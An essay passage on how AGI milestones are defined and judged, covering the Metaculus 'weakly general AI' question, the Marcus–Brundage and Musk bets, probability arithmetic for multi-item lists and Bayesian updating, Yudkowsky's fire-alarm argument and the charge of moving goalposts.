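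π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes, and Figure's robot handled a full dishwasher at a useful speed, but nobody has shown a robot doing both with fewer than one failure in a hundred attempts. As with self-driving cars, getting from one good run to a hundred may take years.

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed a similar test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso for most of a day in November 2025, but on a machine it had practised with. In an unfamiliar house, it would have to find the coffee, work out how the machine opens and notice that the water tank is empty. A robot could do all this and still be unable to read a contract, so passing the test would clearly fall short of AGI. The coffee test is a better measure of adaptability than the dishwasher test, which has a much clearer rule for reliability.

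### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Separate machines could have won the bet against Barnett and Besiroglu, one by doing mathematics and another by washing dishes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked instead for one system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
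- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. Without such a rule, a developer could put four specialised programs behind one menu and claim to have passed the milestone. The rule still allows some special preparation. One critic pointed out that a developer could train a single language model on just these tasks, and it would count as one system even if the training made it worse at others.

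The medal condition is awkward because the Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so nobody can win the medal any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as ambiguous. A judge now has to decide what an equivalent test would be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A good interrogator adapts to a system's weak points, unlike puzzle sets and games.

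Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that only the Atari condition remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. His account is too generous. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande, well short of 90%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, but they chatted for only five minutes, and the model had instructions to play a particular character. Without the character, it fooled them 36% of the time.

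Mollick named three different models, so even if he were right about each test, he didn't show that one model could pass them all. The newest models could probably meet the first three conditions together, but outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in their training data. The Atari game is difficult because the player gets almost no points until it has completed a long series of actions correctly. Older programs needed far more than 100 hours of practice to explore all the rooms. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that a general model could now learn the game faster, but online guides to it would make a success hard to interpret. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows only 30 minutes of learning.

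The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved a great deal.

| When people made the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 |
| 2023 | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

The figures for 2020 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In the latest Metaculus forecast, from about 1,800 people, the middle half of the probability runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The start of that range had already passed when the site displayed it. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, and others may think a suitable system exists but nobody has run the tests.

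A separate Metaculus question covers a "general AI system" and has harder conditions, including robotics and a longer Turing test. Its median is 8 November 2030, about three years after the median for weakly general AI. Forecasters therefore treat weakly general AI as a milestone well short of AGI, even though one system has to meet all four of its conditions.

### Marcus's bets with Musk and Brundage

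Gary Marcus has used lists to challenge people who expect AGI soon. In May 2022, Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't, and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that others soon raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when they published the article.

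For Musk to win the bet he was offered, an AI would have had to do at least three of five things: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He might have done well to accept, since forecasters in January 2025 gave a 96% chance that AI would meet at least three of the conditions before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

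Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he challenged this prediction too, and that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. By the end of 2025, the best systems still lacked long-term memory.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

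| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; formalise proofs from the mathematical literature |

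The bettors left out robotics because Brundage had followed it less closely and they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems.

The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, because 20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.91. Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, though only 54 people had taken part.

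The bet is still open. Since that forecast, AI has become able to translate long proofs into Lean, so the mathematical task looks achievable, although the bettors agreed that a system must succeed on all 20 papers in a test. Brundage also needs AI to succeed at one or more of the three creative tasks (the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries), because without them it can do at most seven tasks.

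The Navier–Stokes proof might be the best candidate for a Nobel-quality discovery, though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The copies of the model that found it worked for about 880,000 hours in total. To stay within the $1 million limit, each copy would have to cost less than about $1.14 an hour. The judges may treat the limit as a guide, but they will have to say so.

This list is less useful as a milestone short of AGI, because Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But few people could write a prizewinning novel, so an AI could match an ordinary adult at everything and still fail the test.

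### How the rule for combining items changes the odds

The three lists require two successes out of seven, four out of four, and eight out of ten. Suppose a forecaster gives each event on a seven-item list a 20% chance. If the events are independent, the chance of at least two is:

1 − 0.8^7 − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6 ≈ 42%

The subtracted terms are the chances of no successes and of exactly one. If instead all the items succeed or fail together, because one advance would achieve them all, the chance is only 20%. Correlation raises the chance of winning when a bettor needs nearly every item.

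| Rule | Chance of each item | If independent | If they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 7 | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| All 4 of 4 | 80% | 41% | 80% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 80% | 68% | 80% |

Real items fall in between. Better reasoning helps with both MATH and the Olympiad but does little to improve a robot's grip. When Barnett conceded, a forum participant objected that seven weak milestones didn't guarantee a loss, since AI's progress on them should be correlated. The objection was sound, but it matters less when several items are very likely.

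A rule that accepts any two successes also makes a list vulnerable to design mistakes. If its authors overestimate the difficulty of two items, AI is likely to pass those first. Barnett and Besiroglu made that kind of mistake with MATH. If a rule requires every item, one obsolete contest or missing record can delay the result for years. Requiring eight out of ten is a reasonable compromise, provided the hard items aren't so hard that they decide the bet by themselves.

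### How much a success should change a forecast

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, which we can call "AGI is near". An AI then passes a milestone. How far the forecast should rise depends on how likely the success was if AGI is near (a) and if it isn't (b). Bayes' rule gives:

new probability = (0.2 × a) ÷ (0.2 × a + 0.8 × b)

| Chance of passing if AGI is near | Chance of passing if it isn't | Probability that AGI is near, after a pass | After a failure |
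|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

Passing a test raises the forecast a lot only if a pass would have been surprising unless AGI were near. A specialised program might well pass a chess test decades before AGI, so that test belongs in the 60% row or one where a pass is even weaker evidence. Learning an arbitrary office job within a week might belong in the 10% row, but nobody knows the true figures. Two people who agree on the score and on Bayes' rule can therefore reach 27% and 69% because they choose different rows.

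Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. In the first row, a pass multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 1.5, while a failure cuts them to a quarter. Barnett and Besiroglu's list was suited to detecting this kind of failure because its tasks would be trivial for an AGI. If no system could do them, that would have been good evidence that AGI was not close. It doesn't follow that success at them shows AGI is close.

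Several successes are stronger evidence than one only if each is separate evidence. Suppose a claim starts at 20% probability, and a model would have a 90% chance of passing each of five tests if the claim were true and a 60% chance if it were false. Five independent passes would raise the claim's probability to about 65%. If one advance produced all five, they should count as one pass, which would raise it only to 27%. News reports that list a model's records on a dozen similar tests therefore tend to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

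Forecasters can also predict scores well without knowing what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for five benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Half of the same forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Their one-year record is a reason to trust their next benchmark forecast, but it is much weaker evidence for their date for human-level AI.

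### Fire alarms and canaries

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no milestone would ever make people agree that AGI was near. He cited a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

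Yudkowsky sees no signal that would settle whether AGI is near, because somebody can always explain away a success by saying that the task was easier than it looked. Inventors have misjudged even their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. After each breakthrough in AI, researchers still won't know how many more they need. Yudkowsky concludes that they should work on the dangers of AGI now, since a clear signal may never come.

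Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone were more hopeful about warning signs. In 2021, they proposed looking for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. Experts would list the abilities that AI lacks and draw arrows from each to the others it would make possible. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because progress on it could lead to rapid progress elsewhere. One of their examples is flexible memory, which lets a system store what it learns, retrieve it in a new situation and correct it later.

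It is better to choose a milestone by which other abilities it would make possible than by how impressive it would be. Winning at chess impressed people but made few other abilities possible. A model that remembered its work for months could improve at programming, research and managing projects. GPT-3 would clearly fail a test of flexible memory, and a system could pass one while still being bad at most jobs.

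The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Yudkowsky mainly claims that no sign will persuade everybody, while Cremer and Whittlestone want signs that help governments and researchers prepare. A government can plan what to do when a canary appears without universal agreement. But the method works only if the experts draw the arrows correctly. Many of them once thought that chess depended on general intelligence, and an ability that looks central on a diagram may turn out to have a simpler substitute. Saved notes, for example, might replace flexible memory well enough for a model to finish a project, without letting it learn from the project as a person would.

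Reactions to ChatGPT show that agreement is hard because people can see the same systems and disagree about what their successes mean. In the 2023 forum discussion *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, one participant said that the fire alarm had been ringing since 2017 or 2020 and was already deafening. Another predicted an investment bubble and no AGI for at least ten years.

### Do critics move the goalposts?

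People who think AGI is near often accuse sceptics of replacing each test as soon as AI passes it. This is sometimes fair, but sceptics answer that the old tests were poor. Yudkowsky, who is no sceptic about AGI, gave a reason why the tests AI passes would often be poor. We don't know in advance which hard-looking tasks have an easy solution, so the first ones AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty we overestimated. Passing a test is therefore evidence of progress, but also evidence that the test was easier than we thought.

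Barnett's reaction to Minerva shows how hard it can be to tell a good correction from an excuse. He said he had mainly learned from the result that MATH was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, so newer models might have done much better all along. Another participant replied that this was a reason to expect AGI sooner, because existing models were more capable than anyone had measured. He offered to replace MATH with a test Barnett considered hard enough, at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no good dataset and had learned how hard it was to design a bet.

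His criticism of MATH was correct, since he had looked at the problems and could say what was wrong with them. But in terms of the Bayesian example, he had moved the test from the 10% row to about the 60% row after seeing the result. Such a revision is legitimate when new evidence about the test supports it, but it would be easier to trust if the sceptic had examined the test before betting or accepted a harder one afterwards.

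Optimists can also change the criteria, by making them easier to meet. For example, they might count GPT-3's 77.7% as success on a test that requires 90%, or credit one "system" with the results of three models. To prevent changes in either direction, bettors should write down the pass mark, the conditions and their estimates of a and b before anyone knows the result, and then let someone with no stake in the bet apply them.
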